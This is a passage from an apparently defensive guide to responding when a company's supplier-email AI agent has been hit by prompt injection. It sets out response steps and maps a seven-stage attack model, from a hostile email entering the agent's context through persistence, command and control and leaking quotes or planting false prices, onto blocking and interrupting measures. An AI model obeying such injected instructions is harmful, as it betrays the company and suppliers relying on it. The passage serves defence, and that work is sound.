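6. **Recheck reports made since.** The starting point is the day the agent first read the message, which may be weeks before anyone noticed a problem. The purchasing manager holds new orders and compares recent recommendations with invoices and signed quotes.
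7. **Establish what data was reachable.** The team separates what the agent had permission to open, what it retrieved after reading the message, and what it sent. If the log is incomplete, the team should assume the worst case that the remaining evidence allows. Any passwords or login codes in that data need replacing.
8. **Notify those affected and the provider.** The provider needs the message, the session's identifier and the exact times. Suppliers whose quotes may have leaked need to know which ones.

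The last step often has to start before the seventh is finished. Contracts may set a deadline for telling suppliers, and EU law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The team should therefore tell the manufacturer's lawyers on the first day, and the first notice can list what the team has yet to establish.

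The team should rehearse the first three steps with a test copy of the agent. This would show, for example, whether disconnecting the mailbox also erases the session's history, in which case the team has to export the history first.

### Where each measure interrupts an attack

Brodt and colleagues divide attacks like these into seven stages, by analogy with conventional malware, though an attack may skip some of them. The table applies the stages to the supplier agent.

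| Stage | What happens at the manufacturer | What blocks it in advance | What interrupts it during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A hostile email enters the agent's context | Cleaning the text | Isolating the message |
| Privilege escalation | The email gets the model to do something its training or instructions forbid | Training, and permissions that software enforces | Stopping the agent |
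| Reconnaissance | The agent looks for data and tools the attacker could use | Narrow connectors | Revoking access |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | Leaving memory off | Isolating the message, and inspecting memory and files |
| Command and control | The agent fetches new instructions from the attacker's website | No web tool in the private session | Stopping the agent |
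| Lateral movement | The agent sends or saves text that reaches other agents | No permission to send, and a restricted report folder | Isolating copies of the text |
| Action on objective | A quote leaves, or a false price enters the report | Closed exits, and a check on each order | Revoking access, and rechecking reports |

Persistence is the stage that most affects the order of the response, and Brodt and colleagues divide it into two forms. Instructions in the agent's memory return in every session, while instructions in an email return only when the agent retrieves that email again. The supplier agent rereads its mailbox every Friday, so if responders clear its memory but leave the email in place, the attack could restart a week later.

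Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. By their count, none of the three from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 later ones did. None of the 36 went beyond five. Many were researchers' demonstrations, so the trend partly reflects what researchers chose to try. The attacker could keep sending new instructions through the AI application itself in only two cases, an attack on ChatGPT and the Reprompt attack on Copilot.

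They also review 21 kinds of countermeasure, but class only three as ways to reduce the damage after an attack has succeeded: resetting memory, detecting text that copies itself into the agent's output, and canary tokens. All three are poorly suited to finding a false price, because that attack may need only the first and last stages and involve no memory entry, copied text or stolen data. The purchasing manager's comparison of the price with the last paid invoice may be the only check that stops it.
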